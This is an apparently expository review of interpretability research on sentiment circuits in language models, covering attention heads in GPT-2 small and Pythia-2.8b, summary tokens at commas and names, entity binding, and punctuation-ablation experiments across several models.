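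The true share is probably somewhat higher, because this measurement leaves out the writer 6.4 and the reader 9.10, but it would have to be several times higher to match direct reading. The comparison is rough because Tigges and colleagues report no individual figures for the direct readers beyond the 5% threshold. Still, their numbers give no evidence that the summary at "movie" is necessary for GPT-2 small to finish a review this short. The evidence that the route exists is stronger than the evidence that it is important. Path patching and the layer sweep both identify the same word, and the writers are in lower layers than the readers, as the route requires.

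Because every prompt uses the same template, it is difficult to tell which property of the second "movie" determines why some heads write to it. The word is always the name of the thing under review, the subject of "is" and the second-to-last token, so a head that responded to any of these properties would behave the same way on this task. If the prompt ended with "This movie, on the whole, is", a head that tracks the film should still write to "movie", while one that tracks the second-to-last position should write to the comma before "is". Tigges and colleagues say that more varied sentences would help to separate the components that process sentiment from those that perform a particular task.

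The circuit, as the researchers drew it, contains only heads, so it also leaves the role of the MLPs open. The layer-7 MLP runs after 7.1 and 7.5 have written to "movie" and before 8.5 reads from it, so it could change the summary. The later MLPs could also be largely responsible for turning positive sentiment at "is" into a higher score for "great".

The wording became more cautious between the two versions. In 2023 Tigges and colleagues wrote that they had identified "the circuit responsible" for the task and that the model performs "a simple, interpretable algorithm". In 2024 they wrote that their results suggest there is such a circuit. The list of heads and the validation figures stayed the same, and the later wording fits them better.

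### Looking for the heads in a novel

Sagimbayeva and Dong (2025), in *Encoding Brain Regions with Sentiment-Relevant Circuits in LLMs*, looked for sentiment heads in ordinary prose to find out whether such heads help explain why language model activations can predict human brain activity. They used a chapter of Harry Potter because people had read it in a brain scanner. They made 92 items by pairing a sentence with a version of opposite sentiment. In one, Harry had never believed he would meet a boy he "hated" more than Dudley, and the altered version replaces "hated" with "loved".

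The task was to classify each sentence as positive or negative. Sagimbayeva and Dong patched one head at a time, replacing its activations at every token with those from the altered version of the sentence. They kept any head whose patch lowered accuracy by more than 5%, a threshold they adapted from the movie-review work.

In GPT-2 small, no single head had any effect on accuracy. However, head 7.5 had a notable effect in a version of GPT-2 further trained on the sentiment of tweets, as did head 9.2 in a version further trained to summarize news. Both heads belong to the movie-review circuit, 7.5 as a summary writer and 9.2 as the head that reads from both "movie" and the adjective. If someone picked one head at random from each model, both would be among the circuit's nine only about 0.4% of the time. But Sagimbayeva and Dong mention these two heads as examples, not a complete list, so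 the overlap is less impressive than that figure suggests.

They suggest that GPT-2 small spreads sentiment over many heads and that further training concentrates it in a few. A simpler explanation for the lack of an effect in GPT-2 small is that the model was hardly doing the task. It got 64 of the 92 items right, but 63 of the 92 were negative, so always answering "negative" would have scored 63. GPT-2 small answered "negative" 87 times, and these totals imply that three of its five "positive" answers were right. Its answers depended so little on sentiment that there was almost nothing for a patch to disrupt.

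Accuracy is also a coarse measure for this search. The model is so strongly biased towards "negative" that a head could shift the logit difference by 7%, as head 7.1 does on movie reviews, without changing any answer. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the nine heads.

The models with further training had the opposite bias, answering "positive" 78 and 79 times. Only 29 items were positive, so these models got at most 43 and 42 right, fewer than half. Even so, one result from the tweet-trained model is informative. Patching all its selected heads together lowered accuracy by about 70%, leaving at most 13 correct answers. A model that always gave the same answer would get at least 29, so a change in bias alone can't explain the drop. The patch pushed answers towards the wrong label, as expected if the heads carried sentiment from the altered sentences. Patching the same number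 of random heads in the same layers had no meaningful effect.

Sagimbayeva and Dong chose the heads for their effect on the same 92 items, so the drop would probably be smaller on new sentences. Patching the selected heads also reduced the match with brain activity in language regions more than patching random heads did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

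## The mood-story circuit in Pythia-2.8b

In a mood story, a head can't simply collect sentiment from every sentiment word, as it can in a movie review, because the two characters' attitudes would cancel out. In one version, John hates parties, Anne loves them, and the text breaks off at "John feels very". Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8b handles this with summary tokens in two stages. Sentiment collects first at the comma after "John hates parties", then at the repeated "John" and the word "feels". They identified six of the model's 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32) that carry the sentiment from the comma to the answer.

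### From "hates" to "nervous"

With the opening marker at position 0, the first "John" is at position 1, "hates" at 2 and the comma at 4. Anne's "loves" is at 12 and her comma at 14. The last three tokens are "John" at 33, "feels" at 34 and "very" at 35. The information moves in this order:

1. Before layer 12, John's dislike of parties reaches the comma at position 4. The heads responsible are unknown.
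2. At the repeated "John" and at "feels", heads 12.2, 12.17, 14.4 and 20.10 attend back to that comma and write John's attitude into the streams at those two tokens.
3. At "very", heads 12.2, 14.4, 17.19, 20.10 and 22.5 attend to "John" or "feels" and bring the attitude forward, which raises the score of "nervous" relative to "excited".

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the comma at position 4 can carry information about "hates" but not about "avoids" or Anne, which come later. Any contribution from "avoids" must take another route, possibly through the full stop at position 10, which comes after both verbs. Anne's comma comes after John's whole sentence, so a head that writes there has to select "loves" over "hates".

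### The evidence for each head

Tigges and colleagues used the same backward search as for the movie reviews. In their example, John hates parties and Mary loves them in the original prompt, and the flipped prompt swaps their attitudes. They used path patching with the final residual stream as the receiver and found five heads with the largest effects on the logit difference: 17.19, 22.5, 14.4, 20.10 and 12.2. They don't report the effect sizes or the threshold they used, so readers can't rank the five heads or tell how much larger their effects were than those of the other heads.

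Value-weighted attention then suggested where each head gets its information. From "very", the most attention always went to the repeated name or "feels". Neither word has sentiment of its own, so earlier heads must have put that information there. From those two tokens, the most attention went to the comma after the queried character's preference phrase. Path patching confirmed that the information that heads 12.2, 14.4 and 20.10 read from these positions affected the answer.

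The researchers found head 12.17 one step further back in the circuit. It attends from "John" and "feels" to the comma and writes its output at "John" and "feels". They report no role for it at "very". They call it by far the most important head of this kind but do not name the others. It reads from one summary token and writes to another, so it is both a summary reader and a summary writer.

| Head | At the repeated name and "feels" | At "very" | Named heads it could build on |
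|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2 | reads the comma | reads the name and "feels" | none |
| 12.17 | reads the comma | no reported role | none |
| 14.4 | reads the comma | reads the name and "feels" | 12.2, 12.17 |
| 17.19 | does not read the comma | reads the name and "feels", also full stops | 12.2, 12.17, 14.4 |
| 20.10 | reads the comma | reads the name and "feels" | 12.2, 12.17, 14.4 |
| 22.5 | does not read the comma | reads almost only "feels" | 12.2, 12.17, 14.4, 20.10 |

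The last column lists the heads in early enough layers to have supplied sentiment to the name or "feels". This is inferred from the order of the layers, and nobody has measured the individual connections.

The evidence is most detailed for heads 12.2 and 12.17. One plot averages their value-weighted attention and shows that both "John" and "feels" attend heavily to the relevant comma and less to the other words of the phrase. For a second plot, the researchers used path patching. They patched the residual stream at each layer and position and measured the change in the logit difference that passed through the two heads' value inputs. Patching the comma positions caused the largest drop, so what the heads copy from the commas affects the answer. However, both plots combine the two heads, so one head could account for most of what they show.

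Tigges and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the comma-reading heads relied "partially" on the comma, but in the 2024 version of the paper they wrote "primarily". The caption of the path-patching plot, which is the same in both versions, supports only the claim that the commas matter more than any other position. The other words of the phrase could still have a larger effect in total. In a separate experiment on the whole model, punctuation had about as much effect as the phrases before it. This is closer to "partially", though these two heads may depend on commas more than the model does overall.

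Oddly, head 17.19 attends to the full stops that end John's and Anne's preference sentences, as well as to the name and "feels". If each full stop stores its sentence's attitude, equal attention to both would cancel the attitudes out. To avoid this, the head would have to weight John's full stop more heavily, or the full stops would have to store something other than opposite attitudes. The researchers do not say which, and the head's attention to full stops may contribute little to its effect.

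### How one head can do two jobs

Three heads, 12.2, 14.4 and 20.10, both write to the name and "feels" and read from them. A head runs at every token with the same weights, so the same head can copy from the comma when it runs at "John" and from "John" when it runs at "very". One simple rule might cover both cases, such as attending to whichever token most usefully stores the relevant person's attitude.

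A head cannot use its own output, because it runs at all tokens at the same time. When head 14.4 attends from "very" to "John", it reads only what layers 0 to 13 have written at "John". Only heads in later layers, such as 17.19 and 20.10, can read what 14.4 writes there. Tigges and colleagues explain that the double role is possible because the heads are in different layers, so later heads can read what earlier ones have stored.

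This explanation works for 14.4 and 20.10 but not for 12.2. No named head comes before layer 12, so when 12.2 reads the name and "feels" from "very", neither its own output nor that of 12.17 has reached those tokens. If 12.2 gets John's attitude from them, some unnamed head in layers 0 to 11 must have put it there. The researchers mention other heads of the same type as 12.17, and one of those could be early enough. Alternatively, 12.2 might get part of its effect at "very" directly from the comma, which could receive some of its attention without being the top token. Either way, the six named heads do not form a complete chain for 12.2, one of the five heads that act directly on the answer.

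A path-patching experiment could settle this. The researchers could use the value input of head 12.2 at "very" as the receiver and patch the streams at the comma, the name and "feels" separately. If the patches at the name and "feels" had an effect, they could then patch the earlier heads one at a time to find which one writes the information to "very".

### The unfinished parts

Tigges and colleagues say they wanted to learn what matters for sentiment and how much of it passes through summary tokens, not to reverse-engineer the whole circuit. In the main text of the 2023 version, they say they identified "the circuit" for the mood stories, but the appendix to that version gives the more modest description. The revised version drops the stronger claim.

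The largest gap is at the start of the circuit, where the researchers name no head that writes to the comma. They looked into which components matter through the comma but did not work this out in detail. Heads 12.2 and 12.17 read from the comma in layer 12, so any head that supplies them must be in layers 0 to 11, which contain 384 heads. The next step would be to patch each of those heads in turn, using the values of 12.2 and 12.17 at the comma as receivers.

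Such a head might simply copy from two tokens back. In every story the verb is two tokens before the comma and the name is three tokens before it, so this head would copy "hates" to John's comma and "loves" to Anne's without processing any grammar. Testing a phrase such as "John hates going to big parties," where the verb is farther from the comma, would show whether the head locates the verb or copies from a fixed position.

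The researchers also report no group test of the six named heads like the one that flipped 97% of the movie-review answers. The heads could therefore account for most of the model's behaviour on this task or for a modest part of it.

In a further experiment, the researchers patched the commas in one condition and the phrases before them in another, and plotted how much each head's contribution to the drop in logit difference changed. Some heads responded mainly to the phrases, others mainly to the commas, and one strongly to both. The researchers take this as a sign that the model may have learned to read summaries as a separate ability, using partly different heads from those that read sentiment words directly. The plot doesn't label the heads, so it isn't clear which of them are the six in the table. If the phrase-sensitive heads are not among those six, the description above leaves out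 a direct route from "hates" to the end of the story.

### How does a head find the right comma?

The comma readers attend to John's comma when the story ends with "John feels very". In half of the stories, the final sentence is about the second character instead, so something presumably directs these heads to the right character, but the attention patterns don't show how.

The patching experiments can't reveal it either, because of how the researchers paired the prompts. The flipped prompt changes both characters' attitudes but keeps the names in place. John is still the first character, his comma is still at position 4, and the model still has to infer his mood. A head that marked John's comma with his name could therefore have the same output in both runs, and the search would miss that head even if the task depended on it.

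Here is an invented example of the problem. Suppose that a head at the repeated "John" puts a weight of 0.5 on John's comma and 0.1 on Anne's, and that the values there contribute −2 for dislike and +2 for enthusiasm. Its output is

$$0.5 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times 2 = -0.8$$

Exchanging the attitudes changes this to +0.8. Asking about Anne instead also changes it to +0.8 if the two weights swap over:

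$$0.1 \times (-2) + 0.5 \times 2 = +0.8$$

In the first case the stored information has changed, and in the second the head attends to a different position. The researchers varied only the stored information.

The second kind of change needs a pair with the same story and a different queried name. This table compares three possible partners for the original prompt:

| Story | Queried name | Answer | Differs from the original in |
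|---|---|---|---|
| John hates, Anne loves | John | nervous | (original) |
| John loves, Anne hates | John | excited | the four verbs |
| John hates, Anne loves | Anne | excited | the last name |
| Anne hates, John loves | John | excited | the first two names |

The partner that asks about Anne is the most useful one. It is identical to the original up to position 32, so the streams at all those tokens are identical too, including the ones at both commas. Only the last three positions can differ. In the same notation as for frozen attention, with $A'$ and $v'$ now taken from the run that asks about Anne, the difference in what a head delivers to token $i$ is

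$$\Delta_i = \sum_{j \le 32} (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\,v_j + \sum_{j=33}^{i} (A'_{ij} v'_j - A_{ij} v_j)$$

The first sum contains everything the head takes from the two characters' sentences, and it changes only if the attention weights change. With this pair, freezing the attention patterns would remove the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

A researcher could replace only the query of head 12.17 at "John" with its query at "Anne" in the other run. If attention then moved to Anne's comma and the answer moved towards "excited", the query would be selecting the person. Path patching into that query could find the heads that supply it. Wang and colleagues used this method to find the heads that steer name-copying in the two-name task. The query at the repeated "John" might depend only on the name itself, but at "feels" an earlier head would first have to copy the name from the previous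 token.

The comma must also supply a key that matches the query. The comma starts out as the same vector for both characters, so it must acquire something that distinguishes them, such as a name or a record of its place in the story. The partner prompt in the last row swaps the first two names and leaves the verbs alone. Patching the keys at the two commas from that prompt would show whether they carry the names. Tigges and colleagues included every combination of first, second and queried name in their dataset, so neither comparison would require new stories.

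### Hypotheses from research on binding

Researchers call the link between an entity and its attributes binding. Several studies propose ways language models might form this link, but none tests the mood stories, so they offer only hypotheses here about how 12.17 and the other readers find the right comma.

Feng and Steinhardt, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), propose that a model gives each entity an abstract label, a binding ID, and gives the same label to that entity's attribute. In their notation, the activations for the $k$-th entity $e$ and its attribute $a$ are

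$$Z_{E_k} = \Gamma_E(e, k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = \Gamma_A(a, k)$$

where $\Gamma_E$ and $\Gamma_A$ are functions that combine the content with the label. To answer a question about an entity, the model looks for the attribute with the same $k$. In the mood story, John and his dislike would have label 0, and Anne and her enthusiasm would have label 1. John's comma would then contain both a negative attitude and the label 0. A comma reader would use the label in its key to find the comma, and copy the attitude through its value.

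Feng and Steinhardt support this by swapping the activations of two attributes. The model still pairs each attribute with its original entity, because the label moves with the attribute. If the model looked attributes up by their position in the text, the pairing would change. The same test would work on the mood stories. If the activations at the two commas were swapped, a model that used labels should still answer "nervous" for John, while one that used positions should lean towards "excited". The activations at the full stops and the sentiment words might need to be swapped too, or the model could use those instead.

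They also made finer changes that alter the binding ID but not the attribute. A change of this kind would be the most direct test of the mood-story circuit. If swapping only the binding IDs at the two commas changed the answer for John to "excited", the sentiment direction could not explain it, because the sentiment stored at each comma would be the same as before. The flipped prompts of Tigges and colleagues instead change the attribute $a$ and keep the binding ID $k$ the same.

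Later work makes a single mechanism look less likely. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports tests on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and ten binding tasks, and argues that models do not retrieve bound entities purely by position. The positional mechanism worked well near the beginning and end of the context but became diffuse and unreliable in the middle. The models combined it with lexical and reflexive mechanisms, which gave sharper signals. In the mood story, positional retrieval would use John's place as the first character to fetch the first attitude. Lexical retrieval would use the name "John" to find the attitude bound to it. Reflexive retrieval would follow a pointer to the attitude word itself.

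In a story with two characters, one comes first and the other last, so position alone could be enough to solve the task. The mood-story task is therefore a poor test of which mechanism Pythia-2.8b uses. In a story with five guests, errors concentrated on the second, third and fourth would suggest that the model relied mostly on position.

Patching the stream at the repeated "John" could separate the mechanisms even with two characters. The original prompt is again the one in which John comes first and hates parties. In both source prompts John comes second, and the last word before the patch is the same name, so the name itself gives the model no reason to change its answer:

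| Source of the patch | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne hates, John loves, "John feels" | excited | nervous | excited |
| Anne loves, John hates, "John feels" | excited | nervous | nervous |

A positional record from either source refers to the second character, who is Anne in the original story. A binding ID that depended on order of appearance would give the same results as position, so telling the two apart would still require exchanging the commas. The patch also has to go in at an early layer, before a head copies John's attitude to his repeated name. After that, the patch transfers the attitude as well, and the results look the same as for reflexive retrieval.

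Research on pronouns suggests what the intermediate steps might look like. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) studied how Qwen3-1.7B completes sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". The next word can be "them", for both women, or "her", for one. The paired prompts replace "sister" with "bike", which makes "them" less suitable. They generated 300 openings of each kind, kept those where the model predicted the plural pronoun, and measured how much each patch changed that pronoun's probability.

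Dang and colleagues describe three types of head. Head 13.6 attends from a pronoun to the person it refers to, for example from "he" to "John". Head 17.9 attends from the last token to the phrase that could form a plural, such as "Mary and her sister". Heads 23.12 and 23.13 then attend to the candidates and affect the choice of pronoun. They compare this last pair with the name-copying heads of Wang and colleagues, and with heads from a 2024 study of entity tracking by Prakash and colleagues, which also select the information that decides the prediction. If the mood story follows this pattern, the readers at "very" would come last, after other heads have identified John and his mood. A head like 13.6 could connect the repeated "John" to the first one and retrieve whatever label or position the model had assigned to him.

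Dang and colleagues also patched the queries, keys and values of the selecting heads separately. Changing the keys and values at the second noun greatly reduced the probability of "them", but changing the query at the last token had no effect. Queries may still matter for choosing a person, because the paired prompts differ in the second noun but share the final words that set up the choice. The flipped mood stories have the same limitation, so patching the query between them would probably do little too. A query patch would be far more likely to have an effect between two stories that differ only in the name before "feels very".

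## Punctuation and names as stores of sentiment

In both circuits, some of the sentiment passes through tokens that have none of their own. On a movie review, GPT-2 small writes it to the second "movie". On a mood story, Pythia-2.8b writes it first to the comma after "John hates parties", and later to the repeated "John" and "feels". Tigges and colleagues call this pattern the summarization motif, which they define as a token storing information that does not inherently belong to it and that the model needs for its task. Showing that the model needs the information is harder than showing that the token stores it. Attention heads add something to the residual stream at nearly every token, so a comma could easily pick up traces of "hates" that no later head uses.

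The word "motif" in this term comes from systems biology, where it means a small pattern that recurs in many networks. The term does not refer to writing summaries. The researchers compare the summary tokens to BERT's classification token, which BERT's designers put at the start of every text to collect information about the whole text. No one assigned commas that role in Pythia, so if the claim is right, they acquired it through training.

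### Phrases against punctuation

Path patching showed that some heads read the comma, but not how much of the answer depends on it. To measure that, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of mood stories with opposite attitudes, froze the attention patterns, and replaced the value vectors (what the heads copy from a token) at chosen positions in Pythia-2.8b:

| Values replaced | Change in logit difference |
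|---|---|
| Phrases before the commas, such as "John hates parties", with the punctuation held at its original values | −38% |
| Commas and full stops only | −37% |
| Phrases and punctuation | −75% |

Holding the punctuation's values fixed separates the two routes from the phrase to the answer. When "hates" becomes "loves", the comma's values would normally change because earlier heads copy the attitude there. With those values fixed, the new attitude can reach the answer only through heads that read the phrase directly. Patching only the punctuation tests the other route, through the punctuation. Since the two effects are almost equal, the researchers conclude that half of the phrases' effect on the answer passes through the summary tokens.

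If the −75% is a percentage change on symmetric prompts, it covers only 37.5% of the gap between the two stories, and punctuation alone covers 18.5%, about half of that. Part of the remainder may come from "avoids" and "joins", which are not in the phrases before the commas, or from effects that can't be seen with attention frozen.

The two versions of the paper describe the punctuation patch differently. In 2023 Tigges and colleagues wrote that they had patched "the two commas alone", while in the 2024 text the patch covers two commas and two full stops. All three percentages are the same in both, so this is probably one experiment with a corrected description. The difference matters because a full stop can also store the sentiment of "avoids", which comes after the comma. If the later description is right, the −37% is the effect of patching commas and full stops together, and there are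 no separate figures for each.

There is no comparable figure for names either. The repeated "John" comes after all the phrases and punctuation, and the heads that write to it read from those earlier tokens. It therefore receives information from both, and its share would overlap with theirs. Measuring that share would take another patch, on the values at "John" and "feels". Until someone runs one, the evidence that names store sentiment is the attention patterns and path patching in the two circuits.

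### The same test in six more models

In the 2024 version, Tigges and colleagues repeated the experiment in larger and newer models. The first three columns of numbers are theirs, and the last two follow from them by arithmetic:

| Model | Phrases | Punctuation | Both | Sum of the parts | Punctuation's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −38% | −37% | −75% | −75% | 49% |
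| Pythia-6.9b | −46% | −68% | −152% | −114% | 45–70% |
| Mistral-7b | −16% | −100% | −155% | −116% | 65–90% |
| Gemma-2b | −68% | −42% | −152% | −110% | 28–55% |
| Gemma-7b | −42% | −52% | −120% | −94% | 43–65% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −71% | −72% | −181% | −143% | 40–61% |
| Qwen-7b | −32% | −36% | −145% | −68% | 25–78% |

The −181% for Qwen-1.8b, like the other totals beyond −100%, is plausible only as a percentage change in the original logit difference. On that reading, the combined patch covers between 60% and 90.5% of the gap on symmetric prompts in the six added models, but only 37.5% in Pythia-2.8b, the model behind the claim about half the effect.

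The models also differ greatly in whether they rely more on punctuation or phrases. In Mistral-7b, changing the punctuation alone eliminates the model's average preference for the right answer, while changing the phrases alone has little effect. In Gemma-2b, the phrases have the larger effect. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model relies more on punctuation relative to phrases. The ratio rises from 0.97 to 1.48 in Pythia, from 0.62 to 1.24 in Gemma, and from 1.01 to 1.13 in Qwen. This could easily be chance, since there are only three pairs.

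The separate effects add up to the combined effect only in Pythia-2.8b. They come to less than half of it in Qwen-7b and to between 72% and 79% in the other five models. A model would produce this pattern if it stored John's attitude redundantly, at both the phrase and the comma, and either copy were enough to favour "nervous".

Because these effects interact, punctuation's share of the total depends on the order of patching. In Qwen-7b, patching the punctuation first lowers the logit difference by 36%, while patching it after the phrases lowers it by a further 113 percentage points. The same four marks therefore account for either 25% or 78% of the total, and the last column of the table gives this range for each model. The midpoint of the range is between 49% and 57% in five models, 41% in Gemma-2b and 77% in Mistral-7b. So "about half" is a fair average over the two orders, but in most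 of these models it does not measure the sentiment that passes only through punctuation.

The shortfall could have a less interesting explanation. The paper describes the combined patch in one place as covering all value vectors and in another as covering the full phrase with its commas. If it included "and avoids them whenever possible", it changed words that neither partial patch touched, and the effects of the partial patches would add up to less than the combined effect even without redundancy. A fourth patch, on the words between the comma and the full stop, would show how much of the difference they explain.

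### Longer stories

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether summaries matter more when the description of a character is further from the question. They cut each description to a single clause, such as "John loves parties.", and followed it with irrelevant text about the character's hat and where he wears it. Then they compared the effect of patching the full stops with the effect of patching the phrases before them:

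| Irrelevant tokens after each description | Effect of full stops divided by effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 tokens of filler, the full stops have 15% more effect than the phrases. Each full stop comes directly after its phrase, so the two are almost equally far from the end of the story. A general tendency to attend less to distant words would therefore not easily explain the difference, and something must favour the full stop in particular.

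However, the researchers report only ratios, which can rise because the full stops have more effect or because the phrases have less. If both effects shrank as the story got longer, the full stops could become relatively more important while contributing less to the answer.

Without filler, punctuation had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases, compared with 0.97 times in the standard mood story. Both stories are on the same subject, but the one without filler has one clause per character, followed by one punctuation mark. The balance between the two routes evidently depends a lot on wording, so the headline figure may not hold for other stories.

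The researchers suggest that summaries may become more important as models take in longer texts. They call the experiment a first step, which is fair, since the longest filler has 22 tokens and current models process many thousands.

### Commas in real film reviews

Templates put a comma in the same useful place every time. To see whether ordinary writing gives the same result, Tigges and colleagues turned to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each sentence and kept those that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Then they replaced either the sentiment direction or the whole residual stream with its average, in every layer:

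| Ablation | Tokens | Change in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction | all | −71% | 62% |
| Random directions | all | under 1% | over 99% |
| Sentiment direction | commas | −18% | 82% |
| Whole residual stream | commas | −17% | 81% |

The abstracts of both versions emphasise accuracy. Removing the direction at the commas lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half of the 38-point drop from removing it everywhere. The 2023 abstract gives these drops as 36% and 76% of the accuracy above chance, which makes them look larger but leaves their ratio unchanged. Measured by logit difference, though, the commas account for about a quarter of the effect (18 out of 71).

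The two measures can diverge because a small loss is enough to change a close decision. Suppose the model favours the right answer by 0.2 on 18 of 100 sentences and by 2 on the other 82. An ablation that lowers every margin by 0.3 cuts the average logit difference by 18%. It also flips the 18 close cases, so accuracy drops to 82%, even though the other sentences lost just as much margin.

Accuracy measures how often the commas determine the classification. The logit difference is a better measure of how much sentiment the model stores at commas, so a quarter is the better estimate of that amount. This is still a lot for such a common and apparently empty token, particularly as the researchers did not ensure that the commas followed phrases with sentiment. The estimate also excludes full stops, so punctuation as a whole could store more.

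The last two rows of the table are almost identical, which suggests that whatever the commas contribute to this task lies mostly along the sentiment direction. DAS can find directions the model does not normally use, but this does not undermine the comma result, because averaging the whole stream gives almost the same values without fitting a direction.

The experiment lacks a control for position. The random directions show that the choice of direction matters, but not that removing it at commas matters more than removing it elsewhere. Averaging the stream at an equal number of other words with no sentiment, such as "the" or "of", would test that. If those words mattered as much as commas, the model would be spreading sentiment over the whole sentence rather than collecting it at punctuation.

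### Stores or resting places?

In Pythia-2.8b, some heads are sensitive to the phrases and others to the commas, and the two groups only partly overlap. This led Tigges and colleagues to suggest that reading summaries could be a separate ability. But a head might also fall into the comma group simply because it attends heavily to punctuation, regardless of what is stored there.

Such heads are common in BERT. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 random Wikipedia passages through the model and recorded where each head attended. Early heads favoured the classification token, middle heads favoured the separator token that marks the end of a segment, and late heads favoured full stops and commas. These tokens often took more than half of a head's attention. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports that the classification token in the last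 layer attended most to the separator on most tasks, but to punctuation on three tasks.

*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, reports that Clark and colleagues suggested attention to a special token works as a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its usual pattern is absent from the text. They thought commas and full stops might serve the same purpose because they are nearly as frequent as the special tokens. They did not conclude that BERT stores information at these tokens. The survey also notes that weighting attention by the length of the vectors involved reduces the apparent attention to special tokens, as the no-op account would predict.

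The 2024 version of the sentiment paper overstates what Clark and colleagues found when it credits them with observing the summarization phenomenon in BERT. They observed attention to punctuation, and their explanation for it is close to the opposite of the idea that punctuation stores information.

Patching can distinguish the two explanations. If a comma only absorbs unused attention, heads copy almost nothing from it, and changing its values should barely affect the answer. Patching the punctuation moved the logit difference by at least 36% in all seven models, so punctuation in the mood stories does more than absorb unused attention. A model could still use a full stop to store a character's attitude in one text and to absorb unused attention in another, so heavy attention to punctuation doesn't by itself establish storage.

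### Keeping the separators and dropping the rest

If models compress each clause into the punctuation after it, they should be able to work without attending to the clause itself. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) built a method around this idea in *SepLLM*. They noticed that when Llama-3-8B worked on a maths problem, separators such as commas, full stops and line breaks received far more attention than nouns and verbs. They then let each token attend only to the first few tokens of the text, all earlier separators, and a fixed number of its nearest neighbours.

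Keeping separators and a window of neighbouring tokens, instead of the full context, cut the memory that Llama-3-8B needs for earlier tokens by more than half on a benchmark of school maths problems, with comparable performance. Part of that success is due to the neighbouring tokens, which also pass information along. A token at the edge of the window already carries information from its own neighbours, gathered in lower layers, so words outside the window can still have an influence without punctuation. The cleanest test of whether separators store information would compare keeping them with keeping an equal number of other tokens.

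Chen and colleagues also trained models with the restriction, including a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. They report reaching the same training loss with 28% less computation. This is good evidence that transformers can learn to summarize clauses at separators, but weaker evidence that ordinary models already do so, because the restricted attention forces a model to put the information there.

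Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, looked at what a single token's activations contain. They combined the activations at token $i$ from all layers into one vector $e_i$, and trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. The score is

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}$ are the words before the token. A low score means that the token retains a lot of its context. On Wikipedia text, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest average scores in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, and nouns were among the highest.

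Punctuation retains a great deal of context, but so does "the", which comes at the start of a phrase, before there is anything in the phrase to summarize. Perhaps words with little meaning of their own leave more room in the vector for context. The scores also show only that a trained decoder can recover the text, not that the model uses it, which the definition of the summarization motif also requires.

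To test use, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted punctuation from the input. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, and on BABILong-4k, where the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text:

| Model | MMLU | MMLU, no punctuation | BABILong | BABILong, no punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8% | 39.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |
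| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 41.1% | 37.3% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0% | 41.9% | 38.8% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2% | 34.8% | 36.6% | 33.3% |

Accuracy drops in every row, by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU and by 2.9 to 5.1 on the long texts. The larger losses on long texts are consistent with the distance experiment in Pythia. But deleting a full stop also removes the sign that a sentence has ended, which makes the text harder for people to understand too. The researchers tried to allow for this by having GPT-4o delete only the punctuation and function words that did not affect the meaning, and accuracy still dropped. They did not compare this with deleting an equal number of other harmless words, so accuracy could have dropped because the text read oddly rather than because the model lost tokens where it stores information.

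### GPT-2 relies on punctuation and Gemma does not

The clearest disagreement comes from Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion on short logic problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Each answer is true, false or unknown, and all three models reached at least 93% accuracy.

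The researchers then set the residual stream to zero at chosen tokens, after one layer at a time. If accuracy collapses when they zero only the full stops and the question mark, those tokens are necessary at that layer. If accuracy stays high when they zero everything else, they are sufficient. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's, although in Gemma it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17.

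The result for GPT-2 is less striking than it looks because the question mark is the last token of the example problem, and classifiers built on GPT-2 usually take their answer from the last token. If this one did, all the relevant information had to reach that position by the last layer, whatever kind of token was there. Consistent with this, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in the last five layers.

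The full stops are better evidence because they come in the middle of the problem. In GPT-2 small, they were necessary in layers 0 to 4 and sufficient in layer 7. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information moves from the full stops to the question mark around layer 7.

They also ran a patching experiment similar to those on the mood stories. They replaced the activation at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one from the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben is purple. If the model answers as though the sentence about Ben were in its input, the full stop's activation must have carried that fact. In GPT-2 small, this worked best at layer 4. In DeepSeek, the success rate jumped from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back. Patching the words of the first sentence stopped having much effect at around the same layers. One would expect both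 changes if these models copy a sentence's content to its full stop early on. In Gemma, patching the full stop had a negligible effect.

On the mood stories, by contrast, patching the punctuation in Gemma-2b changed the logit difference by 42%. The two experiments test slightly different things. Chauhan and colleagues cite the report on Gemma 2, a later generation than the Gemma models in the sentiment work, and they had trained theirs further on logic problems. A 42% shift in the logit difference would also leave most answers unchanged, so an experiment that counts right answers could miss it. The results agree in one respect, since Gemma-2b relies less on punctuation, relative to phrases, than the other six models in the mood-story table.

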